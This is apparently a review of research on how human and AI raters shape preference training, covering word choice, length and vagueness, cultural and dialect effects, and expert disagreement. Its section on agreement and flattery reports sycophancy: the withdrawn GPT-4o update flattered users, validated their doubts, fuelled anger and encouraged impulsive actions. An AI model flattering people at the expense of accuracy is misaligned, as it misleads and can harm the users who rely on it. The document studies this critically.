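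The preference also reversed when the version with more suspect words included "nuanced". Participants chose that version 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, but they noticed the pattern only after seeing the data.

If the preference is real, it could do harm even though it is small. A rater who picks one version 52.4% of the time would probably never notice the habit, but a reward model can learn it from tens of thousands of comparisons. The reward gap between the two versions would be about 0.10. At a β of 0.1, that gap would multiply the trained model's odds of writing the version with more of these words by about 2.6.

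Typicality bias alone would not explain the overuse. The base model rarely wrote "nuanced", so a preference for text that is probable under the base model should have made the word even rarer. Juzek and Ward raise the possibility that raters instead use certain words as signs of good academic writing, especially when they are skimming unfamiliar material.

The researchers excluded 187 of the 400 participants (46.8%), most of them for failing questions that checked whether they were reading the text, and note that earlier studies had similar exclusion rates. If the excluded participants were choosing at random, including them would have weakened the preference from 52.4% to 51.2%, assuming half of all ratings were random. But if people who skim rely more on impressive words, the exclusions may have hidden a stronger preference. Commercial raters also work under time pressure, and we don't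 know how many of them would fail the same checks.

Even a strong and careful preference among raters might not match what users want. Most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North, while many raters live in the Global South. Raters also tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared. Juzek and Ward therefore leave open whether the overuse is a fault, since the model may be meeting its raters' expectations but disappointing other readers. They could not tell whether age, location, dialect or the rating task explained the preference.

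A follow-up, *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026), introduces two measures for finding such shifts in more models without a hand-picked word list. One identifies words that a model overuses, and the other estimates how much of the change came from preference training. Across six model families, the overused words included ordinary ones such as "suggest", "additionally" and "strategy". The measures can locate a shift in training, but they don't show whether the preferences behind it were reasonable.

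### Length, lists and vagueness

Longer answers often contain more information, and lists can make answers easier to follow. To test whether raters reward such features in themselves, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature and changing the rest as little as possible (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025). The features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For example, a specific answer might state that exercise reduces deep abdominal fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague version might state only that exercise helps with weight and supports health.

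For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. Disagreement was highest for vagueness and jargon, at more than 50%, and the reward models chose the vague or jargon-heavy version much more often than people did.

Lists were different because people liked them about as much as the reward models did. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people disagreed with them in about 15% of cases or fewer. The models had learned something that people do reward, whether or not a list made the answer any better.

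Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these habits in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one answer had a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. They suggest that reward models turn slight imbalances like these into strong habits. They describe these choices as human, but Zhang and colleagues classify the dataset's labels as a hybrid of human and AI, so some of the imbalance may have come from AI raters.

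The disagreement rate is an imperfect measure of bias. If people are evenly split on a feature, their majority verdicts are close to random, and even an unbiased reward model will often disagree with them. Comparing how often people and the model choose the exaggerated version is more informative.

The researchers tried to correct the reward models by retraining them on extra comparisons in which an answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and disagreement about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did, so the extra training made them favour both too little.

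People's ratings of ordinary answers also vary with length and format. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of the scored answers in PRISM, whose participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety before their conversations. The study compared a rough text measure of each quality with features that were not on that list, including length, formatting and the language of refusal. These other features were linked to scores at least as strongly as the measures of the listed qualities.

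Participants may still have cared about facts at least as much as length, since a simple text measure cannot detect whether an answer is true. The median answer was only 57 words long, so a longer one may well have been more informative. When Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' impressions of each AI model, people who said they valued a quality did tend to prefer answers from models that others considered strong on it.

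Raters also did not all reward length equally. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their scores, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. At least part of the effect is therefore a real difference in what people want, which a blanket correction for length would remove along with any bias.

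The size of these effects varies between datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports only a modest tendency for people to prefer longer answers. The lengths of chosen and rejected answers overlapped so much that length was a poor predictor of which answer won. It also found that refusals made little difference. Raters probably weigh several features together, including tone. Other researchers have found that raters overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

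### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Two research teams, one led by Ethan Perez and the other by Mrinank Sharma, drew attention to it in 2023. Sharma's team found that people favour answers that agree with the user, so training on their preferences can make models produce more of these answers.

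Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such preference when they made the flattery obvious. Their prompts expressed opinions, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the rewritten answers praised or agreed with the user. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while commercial AI models acting as raters chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Replacing people with AI raters could therefore make the problem worse.

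However, those people were reading praise for someone else's opinion. Users who rate their own conversations are being flattered themselves, and may respond differently. OpenAI had to deal with that kind of feedback in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a slight change in its manner could affect many conversations.

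The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also added more recent data and changed how the model used its memory of users. OpenAI considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Because several things changed at once, it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

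The ratings collected before the launch showed little sign of sycophancy. OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users appeared to like the new version. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

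OpenAI chose to trust the favourable trial results over its testers' vague unease about the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The users in the trial may have reported their preferences accurately, since an agreeable answer can be pleasant to read and still be bad advice. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy, and they had spent much longer with it than someone rating a single answer.

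The testers' unease did not prove that anything was wrong, and OpenAI does not report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. The company still promised to give such impressions more weight. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good.

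## How do culture and language change ratings?

Two careful raters may disagree about an answer because they grew up with different ideas of what is harmful, rude or worth mentioning. To measure how often this happens, researchers need many ratings of the same outputs and a record of who gave them. Few datasets have both. Most projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups of raters.

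### DICES and PRISM

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to make such comparisons possible. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. In the first part, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 people rating each one. In the second, 123 raters in the United States all judged the same 350 conversations.

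Raters filled in a form on whether the chatbot's last reply contained harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, a stance on a controversial topic, or promotion of things like brands and celebrities. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and any "yes" counted as a reason to call the conversation unsafe.

In the second part, racial and ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability. White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer, and multiracial raters had the smallest.

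*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) covers far more countries. Its 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers filled in a survey about themselves and then talked to chatbots, often about values or controversial subjects. They included census-matched samples from Britain and the United States. Each rating is linked to the rater's profile.

DICES raters judged the same text but came from only two countries. PRISM had participants from dozens of countries, but they rated their own conversations, so a gap between two groups could come from different standards or different topics.

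### Differences between cultural zones

The Indian raters in a study may be younger or more often male than the American raters, so a difference in ratings between the countries may be due to age or gender. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, tried to separate the effect of country from those of age and gender. They screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both raters' demographics and where they came from.

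Each rater was assigned to a cultural zone on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which two political scientists based on the World Values Survey. The map places countries on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The zones also reflect history and religion, which is why the Philippines belongs to the Latin America zone.

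The researchers then fitted mixed-effects regressions, which have this general form:

rating = baseline + zone effect + age, gender and ethnicity effects + rater effect + item effect + noise

The rater effect is how far one person's ratings tend to lie above or below those of people with the same background. Including it prevents one strict person who gave 100 ratings from counting as 100 strict people. The item effect does the same for texts that nearly everyone finds harmful. In PRISM, where no two people rated the same item, the researchers adjusted for the type of conversation and the chatbot instead.

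Each zone's coefficient is its estimated gap from the English-speaking zone, for raters with the same age group, gender and ethnicity. The 95% interval gives the range of gaps that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes zero, the data do not establish a gap in either direction. These are the results for PRISM, where the harm score is 100 minus the participant's safety rating:

| Zone | Gap in harm score | 95% interval |
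|---|---|---|
| Confucian | 8.46 | 2.05 to 14.87 |
| Latin America | 4.67 | 0.56 to 8.78 |
| Protestant Europe | 4.31 | 1.12 to 7.49 |
| African-Islamic | 2.85 | -2.24 to 7.95 |
| Orthodox Europe | 2.13 | -2.79 to 7.05 |
| West and South Asia | 1.11 | -1.72 to 3.94 |
| Catholic Europe | 0.36 | -2.14 to 2.86 |

Only the first three intervals exclude zero. Of the other four, the interval for Catholic Europe rules out a gap of more than about three points, while the one for the African-Islamic zone is compatible with a gap of nearly eight. Participants scored conversations on controversial topics 6.08 points more harmful than conversations on topics they chose themselves, a difference about as big as the larger gaps between zones.

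For yes-or-no ratings, the coefficients are differences in log-odds, which are harder to read. In DICES, the coefficient for Indian raters was 1.05 before adjusting for demographics, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.75. Since exp(1.05) is about 2.9, Indian raters' odds of calling a conversation unsafe were about 2.9 times American raters' odds. If an American rater had a 10% chance of calling it unsafe, an Indian rater would have about a 24% chance, with an interval from 14% to 39%.

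Adjusting for demographics raised the DICES coefficient to 1.80. All the Indian raters were categorized as Asian, so the adjusted model in effect compares them with Asian raters in the United States. The interval widened to between 0.56 and 3.03, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though its direction is reasonably clear.

Adding cultural zones to demographics improved predictions in six of the eight datasets. It did not help in DIVE, a dataset of AI-generated images, or in NLPositionality, where 97% of the raters came from a single zone. In CREHate, a dataset of hate speech, zones predicted nothing by themselves and helped only after the researchers adjusted for demographics.

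The choice of proxy for culture also matters. Before adjusting for demographics, Saakyan and colleagues found that zones based on country of birth predicted ratings in DIVE, but zones based on nationality did not. They also tested whether age, gender or ethnicity had different effects in different zones. They found good evidence for this in only one dataset, D3, in which more than 4,000 people in 21 countries rated how offensive texts were. D3 was also the largest dataset and the only one to balance age and gender within each zone, so smaller studies may have missed the effect.

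### Variation within groups

Most of the variation between raters lies within cultural zones. Adding zones to a model that already included demographics reduced the unexplained variance between raters by an average of 4.6% across the eight datasets. Much of that reduction came from CulturalFrames, in which raters judged whether images were stereotypical. The reduction there was 18.5%, but raters from each culture saw a different set of images, so some of it may reflect differences between the images. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is 2.7%.

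In the PRISM model, the standard deviation of the rater effects was about 11.6 points after adjusting for zone and demographics. If these effects follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen people of the same zone, age group, gender and ethnicity would differ by about 13 points on average in how harmful they tended to find their conversations. The largest estimated gap between zones was 8.5 points. In D3, two similar raters would differ by about 0.72 on the offensiveness scale, more than twice the largest gap from the English-speaking zone.

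A rater's country is a poor predictor of their scores. It can still matter to a developer, because individual differences tend to cancel out when many people rate an item, but hiring more raters from one place doesn't remove differences between zones.

National averages can also hide large groups with opposite views. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a Merdeka Center poll of young Malaysians on privileges for Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% favoured equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Even within these groups, roughly a quarter to a third did not share the majority view.

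### Values, readings and use of the scale

A gap between two groups' ratings can have at least three explanations. The groups may hold different values, and so disagree about whether an insult to a church is harmful. They may read the question differently. For example, one group may take "controversial" to cover any mention of a political party, while another takes it to mean partisan advocacy. Or they may make the same judgment but give it different numbers, because one group is more willing to use the high end of the scale. The regressions do not separate these explanations, but some of their results offer clues.

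If the gaps came from the values that the Inglehart-Welzel map measures, a country's position on the map should predict its raters' scores. It did in D3, where raters from more traditional and more survival-oriented countries tended to find texts more offensive. In PRISM, the zones predicted harm scores but neither of the map's two scales did, so the gaps there may come from values that the map doesn't measure, or from something other than values.

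A general habit of choosing lower numbers, rather than a difference in values, might explain the results for the Confucian zone, which covers much of East Asia. Compared with English-speaking raters, its raters gave *higher* harm scores in PRISM but *lower* offensiveness scores in D3, where the gap was -0.18 with an interval from -0.26 to -0.09. PRISM participants had scored safety, and Saakyan and colleagues reversed those scores to measure harm, so raters from the Confucian zone had chosen lower numbers in both datasets.

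The same habit can't explain the ratings from the Latin America zone. Raters there gave lower numbers for safety and higher numbers for offensiveness, so they were more critical in both datasets. Either result could have other causes, since the two datasets involved different people and tasks.

A study could separate the explanations more directly by comparing the groups' scores across items. Suppose one group scores three texts 20, 50 and 80, and another scores them 35, 65 and 95. The constant gap of 15 points suggests that the groups use the scale differently, although the second group might instead be stricter about everything. Giving both groups fixed reference points, such as the examples PluriHarms gave for 0 and 100, helps to distinguish these two possibilities. If the gap then disappears, the groups were probably using the scale differently.

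If the groups disagree about only one text, a difference in how they use the scale is unlikely to be the cause. Asking the raters how they understood the question would then help show whether they differ in their values or in their reading of the question. Cultural consensus theory, a statistical approach from anthropology, can also test whether the members of a group share one set of answers.

### Does a different pool change the result?

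Even modest gaps can matter if they change the labels that developers use. To estimate how often they do, Saakyan and colleagues divided the Inglehart-Welzel map into four quadrants. They called an item culturally sensitive if a majority of raters from exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. A developer who left out raters from that quadrant would label the item safe.

One such item in D3 called the Roman Catholic Church "disgusting" and asked how many more decades it would take to wise up. None of eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. About 10% of items met the definition in most of the datasets, compared with 3% in a comparison of how harmful people found different topics.

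Saakyan and colleagues describe that 10% as a rough estimate, and it depends on how much certainty they require. In their main analysis, they counted an item if the probability that exactly one quadrant objected was above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.7, the average across datasets fell to 3.4%, and with 0.9 it fell to 0.4%.

Some items would also qualify by chance, because a quadrant needed only three raters to count. If two quadrants had the same even split of opinion on an item, the method would still label it culturally sensitive about 22% of the time with three raters from each. Most items had more raters than this, and many were less evenly split, so the share of false alarms should be much lower. A better estimate would subtract the number expected by chance.

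Developers can't yet rely on AI models to fill in for missing raters. Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict each quadrant's verdict. On D3, the only text dataset in the test with all four quadrants, none consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". The models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better. Models trained on the ratings were more useful for finding items the quadrants were likely to disagree on, so that people could check them.

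Changing individual labels does not always change the ranking of models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared two pools of raters that differed in expertise instead of culture. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each compared the same pairs of answers from six AI models. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the pools gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both pools still ranked the six models in the same order.

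A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave a similar result. Its authors and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparisons, and again the ranking of six models did not change.

Jha warns against relying heavily on the stable rankings. Changing pools moved each model's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, so two models less than a point apart could easily swap places. The closest pair in MultiPref was 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would change position is 86%. With twenty, a change is almost certain. These projections assume that the shifts for different models are independent and follow a bell curve, and Jha had only six models to test those assumptions.

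The reversals behind the 9.2% figure could come largely from chance differences between individuals, because two pairs of raters from the same pool would also disagree sometimes. If 80% of people in both pools preferred answer A and 20% preferred B, two unanimous pairs would still pick opposite winners about 11% of the time. MultiPref has only two raters from each pool per comparison, so it cannot be used to measure how often two pairs from the same pool disagree. The 9.2% therefore does not show how much the choice of pool matters for individual labels.

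Jha also had three AI models rate the answers. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. When a developer reports that an AI rater agrees with people 80% of the time, that figure may differ for another group of people.

### Several acceptable answers

A forced choice can make people seem more divided than they are, because raters must pick one answer even when they would be happy with either. Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, was formed in 1963. People who give different dates may know the same history but read the question differently.

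In one study, 20 Malaysians judged AI answers to 107 prompts based on local online discussions. The prompts covered subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people saw each prompt with three answers and could accept all, some or none of them. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. For example, all three raters accepted practical advice about using Malay in a private company, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business practice.

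Chua and colleagues argue that training on a single winner would discard these other answers. They attribute the pattern partly to Malaysia's mix of cultural and regional perspectives. But the 79% can be explained without any such perspectives. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 64.9%. If every judgment were an independent draw with that probability, then

chance that a majority accepts an answer = 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 + 0.649³ = 0.717

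chance that at least two of three answers pass = 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 + 0.717³ = 0.805

About 80% of prompts would have several answers that a majority accepted, simply because people accepted most of what they read. A stricter test gives a similar result. All three participants accepted the same two or more answers on 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

This calculation shows that the headline figure provides little evidence about culture, though the answers are no less acceptable. The participants' written reasons are more informative. In one case, participants accepted an answer that explained a village proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. Researchers could get stronger evidence by asking the same questions in a less diverse country, or by comparing participants from Sabah and Sarawak with those from the peninsula. Chua and colleagues assigned participants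 to prompts at random, so the people judging a regional issue may have had no connection with the region.

A rater may also find two answers acceptable and still have a good reason to prefer one. A reward model would not necessarily discard the other answer, because it gives the same reward to two answers that raters choose equally often.

### Dialect and offensiveness

Raters can also misjudge language that is ordinary to other people. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". A rater who doesn't know the usage may take it for an insult.

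In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labeled offensive in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned the association and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive when its author was African American.

The researchers then tested whether telling raters about the dialect would change their ratings. Some raters saw only the tweets, while others also learned that a tweet was probably in African American English. Raters who had this information were significantly less likely to call the tweets offensive. Both groups read the same words, so the difference must have come from how they interpreted or judged them.

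The most natural explanation is that the information corrected a misreading. It may also have made raters anxious about seeming prejudiced, and some may therefore have excused tweets that really were offensive. Ratings by speakers of the dialect would help settle this. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which African American raters and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters in neither group. That finding supports recruiting raters who know the language, but it does not show that their ratings are always right.

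The labels in Sap's study trained filters for offensive language, but reward models can have a similar bias. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Joel Mire and colleagues tested reward models on texts in African American English and matching texts in the standard English associated with white Americans. Some of the dialect texts were machine translations, and people wrote the others. The reward models' choices matched human preferences about 4% less often, on average, when the texts were in African American English.

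The reward models also often gave the dialect version a lower score than the standard one. They tended to score replies in standard English higher even when the user had written in African American English. A language model trained on these rewards would learn to steer the conversation away from the user's dialect.

Awkward machine translation could account for part of the penalty, so the tests on human-written text are important. Typicality bias could also lower the scores, because dialect text is probably less common in a base model's training data and so less predictable. This would affect users in much the same way as a specific bias against the dialect would.

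### What speakers of a dialect want

A reward model that favours standard English may still reflect what users want. Someone who writes in a dialect may want the chatbot to understand it without wanting replies in it.

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, a 2025 study, Jeffrey Basoah and colleagues had 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang answer questions with help from an AI assistant. The assistant used either standard American English or the participant's own way of speaking. Both groups relied more on the assistant that used standard English. Speakers of African American English also trusted it more and preferred it overall. Speakers of queer slang, however, felt a stronger sense of social presence from the assistant that used their slang.

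These preferences may depend on the task. People who want a correct answer might prefer standard English because they associate it with expertise, but feel differently about a casual chat. Participants may also have objected to a poor imitation of their dialect, or to a company's machine adopting the speech of a group it does not belong to. The study therefore gives developers a reason not to switch dialects automatically, but it doesn't show that speakers would reject a good dialect reply they had asked for.

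In an earlier study, *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Eve Fleisig and colleagues had native speakers of several varieties of English judge ChatGPT's replies. The speakers judged replies to less prestigious varieties, such as African American or Indian English, to be condescending, demeaning or stereotyped more often than replies to standard American or British English, and to show poorer comprehension. Stereotyping became a particular problem when the researchers told the models to imitate the user's style.

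A rater who gives a low score to a reply written in dialect may be right or wrong. It is a mistake to mark the reply down because the dialect itself seems rude or incorrect, and the linguist William Labov argued long ago against treating dialect as a deficit. But the rater may be right that the reply caricatures the dialect, or that this user would have preferred standard English. Only someone who knows the dialect, and preferably the user, can tell these cases apart.

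### Taarof

People can also misunderstand words they know by taking them literally. Taarof is a Persian form of politeness in which people make offers they may not expect others to accept, and refuse things they may want. A taxi driver might say the ride is free, but the passenger is supposed to insist on paying. A guest might refuse tea, and a good host will offer it again.

*We Politely Insist*, a 2025 paper by Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues, tests whether AI models follow the Persian custom of taarof. Its 450 role-play scenarios cover 12 kinds of social interaction and were checked by native speakers. The researchers gave each of five leading models a setting, the two speakers' roles and what one of them had said, then judged whether the model's reply followed the custom. When the situation called for taarof, the models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers. The models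 did better when the prompts were in Persian, so the English results understate how much at least some of them had learned about the custom.

Many of the replies that broke the custom still passed a standard test of politeness. A warm thank-you to the taxi driver is polite by most Western standards, and a rater who had never heard of taarof might give it a high score. The rater may care about courtesy as much as any Iranian does and still make this error, because they don't know that the driver's offer was only a courtesy.

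The researchers also tested 33 people. Native Persian speakers gave the expected response about 82% of the time when taarof was appropriate. People who grew up outside Iran in Persian-speaking families did so about 60% of the time, and non-Iranians about 42%. Each group had only 11 people, so these figures are imprecise, but the order is what we would expect if familiarity with the custom makes the difference.

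Hiring more raters would not correct a misunderstanding that most of them share. Suppose each rater recognizes the right response as often as these participants produced it, independently of the others and with the same chance in every scenario. A majority of three native speakers would then be right about 91% of the time, but a majority of three non-Iranians would be right only 38% of the time, slightly less often than one of them alone. Nearly one in five of the native speakers' own responses also differed from the one the test expected. Some of those may have been slips, and others may reflect real differences among Iranians about when to insist.

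## Do expert raters agree more than lay raters?

Native Persian speakers judged taarof better than other people because they knew the custom. Developers hire doctors and lawyers as raters for a similar reason, since experts should notice errors that other people miss. In mental health, experts' agreement has ranged from very poor to good, even though we might expect people with the same training to agree. The level of agreement depended on whom researchers recruited and how much the rating form left to the experts' own judgment.

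### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored the same 360 chatbot replies. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, delusions, eating disorders, ADHD and other problems. Some messages were blunt and others only hinted at the problem. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them.

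The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that defined each score. They first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and comparing practice ratings. Then they worked alone, without knowing which model wrote each reply, and produced 8,640 scores.

The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or more is excellent.

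| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | -0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | -0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | -0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | -0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
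| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Every single-rater figure is poor. Even correctness, which might seem the most factual of the eight, reached only 0.204.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far, on average, the three scores for a reply lay from their mean. This distance is 0.44 for scores of 4, 4 and 5, and 0.67 for scores of 3, 4 and 5. It was 0.598 for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The paper's summary ranks suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, but its detailed results show a slightly higher figure, 0.602, for replies that might reinforce hallucinations.

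The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about ADHD, by 0.137 points (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256). Suicide was one of the most divisive of the ten topics and ADHD was the least divisive, and comparing extremes tends to exaggerate a difference. Still, the psychiatrists clearly did not agree more about suicide, even though a bad reply could do the most damage there.

### What a negative alpha means

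An alpha below zero means that raters disagreed more than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of -0.203 for boundaries as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative.

Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. The squared difference between their scores is always 4. If we pooled their scores and drew pairs at random, half the pairs would match and the average squared difference would be 2. Alpha is then 1 - 4/2 = -1, although the raters never ranked any two replies in opposite orders.

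The scores for boundaries showed a similar pattern. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%), while another's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Jafari and colleagues point out that when the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave a 2 in 96% of cases. That is only slightly above the 92% we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

A constant gap between raters matters less for training than the low agreement suggests. A rater who scores every reply two points lower than a colleague will still pick the same winner in a pairwise comparison, so the gap would not affect a reward model trained on those choices. But the stricter psychiatrist's scores for boundaries would contribute almost nothing, because nearly all of them were the same.

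### Three clinical outlooks

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three outlooks.

The safety-first psychiatrist began by asking "could this hurt someone?" and did not penalise a harmless reply for being limited, which made their average score the highest of the three, at 4.19. The engagement-centred psychiatrist, who averaged 3.76, worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". The culturally informed psychiatrist, who averaged 3.64, stressed that advice suited to one community may be wrong for another, and that a chatbot knows little about a user's circumstances. This psychiatrist gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional.

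In a made-up example, a user writes that everyone would be better off without them. The chatbot replies that it is sorry they feel this way, that they deserve support, and that they should call a crisis line or speak to a doctor. The psychiatrists might score the reply's boundaries like this:

- The safety-first psychiatrist gives it a 4, because it doesn't claim to be therapy and directs the user to professional help.
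- The engagement-centred psychiatrist gives it a 3. This psychiatrist's scores for boundaries and empathy rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), and the reply is kind but generic.
- The culturally informed psychiatrist gives it a 2, because it never mentions that it is an AI. They might also object that it assumes the user can reach a doctor.

The average score of 3 makes the reply look mediocre and hides why the psychiatrists disagree. If the chatbot added that it was an AI and not a professional, the culturally informed psychiatrist would probably raise their score. The safety-first psychiatrist might not change theirs, and the engagement-centred one might lower theirs if the reminder made the reply seem colder.

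The interviews explain the scores for harm less well. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every factor in their rubric, but they interpret high harm scores as more harm. The culturally informed psychiatrist's scores averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, and they conclude that the psychiatrist found the replies both dangerous and inadequate. If 5 was the best score, the psychiatrist found nearly all the replies safe and was strict only about other qualities. That seems more plausible, because otherwise an expert judged almost every reply from four mainstream chatbots to be close to the worst possible.

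### Are three raters enough?

Jafari and colleagues chose only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so their study can't show how much psychiatrists in general disagree. They chose the three partly for their different specialities and theoretical orientations, which probably increased the disagreement. Only one person represented each outlook, so disagreement that seems to come from outlook could also come from temperament.

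The researchers call their result an existence proof, and three raters are enough to show that shared training, a detailed rubric and a practice session do not guarantee agreement. They also make a stronger claim, that the disagreement reflects clinical philosophy and not error. The evidence for this is good on boundaries, where the culturally informed psychiatrist described a specific rule that accounts for all those 2s. It is weaker elsewhere, because no psychiatrist scored a reply twice to show how consistent they were, and because people can give fluent reasons for choices they never made, as Wu's experiment showed.

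Jafari and colleagues also argue that a larger pool of raters would not resolve the disagreement. This is only partly right. If r is the ICC for one rater, the ICC for the average of k similar raters is

kr/(1 + (k - 1)r)

With r = 0.269, the figure for all factors pooled, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.525, and the average of nine has a reliability of 0.77. For boundaries, where r = 0.087, it would take 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75. A large enough panel would produce an average that another panel could reproduce. But that average would still combine ratings from people who require a disclaimer with ratings from people who don't, so the developer would have to choose between the two rules.

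### Six clinicians who mostly agreed

Other mental health professionals have agreed much more closely when rating how chatbots respond to suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested VERA-MH, an automated safety evaluation in which one AI model plays a user who may be at risk and another scores the chatbot's behaviour. To check the scoring, six clinicians rated 90 of these simulated conversations, with three rating each one.

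The three clinicians had an alpha of 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82), compared with 0.147 for the three psychiatrists with all factors pooled. The clinicians made 450 sets of judgments, one for each of five dimensions in each conversation, and all three agreed on 336 of them (74.7%).

The difference most likely comes from the rating form. The psychiatrists had to judge qualities such as warmth and how deeply a chatbot listened. The VERA-MH clinicians answered 30 items with specific criteria, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts, or had given a valid crisis service that was open around the clock. Raters with different philosophies can usually agree on concrete facts, such as whether the chatbot gave a phone number.

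The form also settled in advance the question the psychiatrists had disagreed on. Under the VERA-MH rubric, a chatbot that fails to remind the user that it is an AI is "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians would have to give that rating whether they thought the reminder essential or unnecessary.

Several other differences probably helped:

- All six clinicians worked for the same company, Spring Health, as did the researchers. They trained together and received general feedback after every 30 conversations, whereas the psychiatrists had been chosen for their differences.
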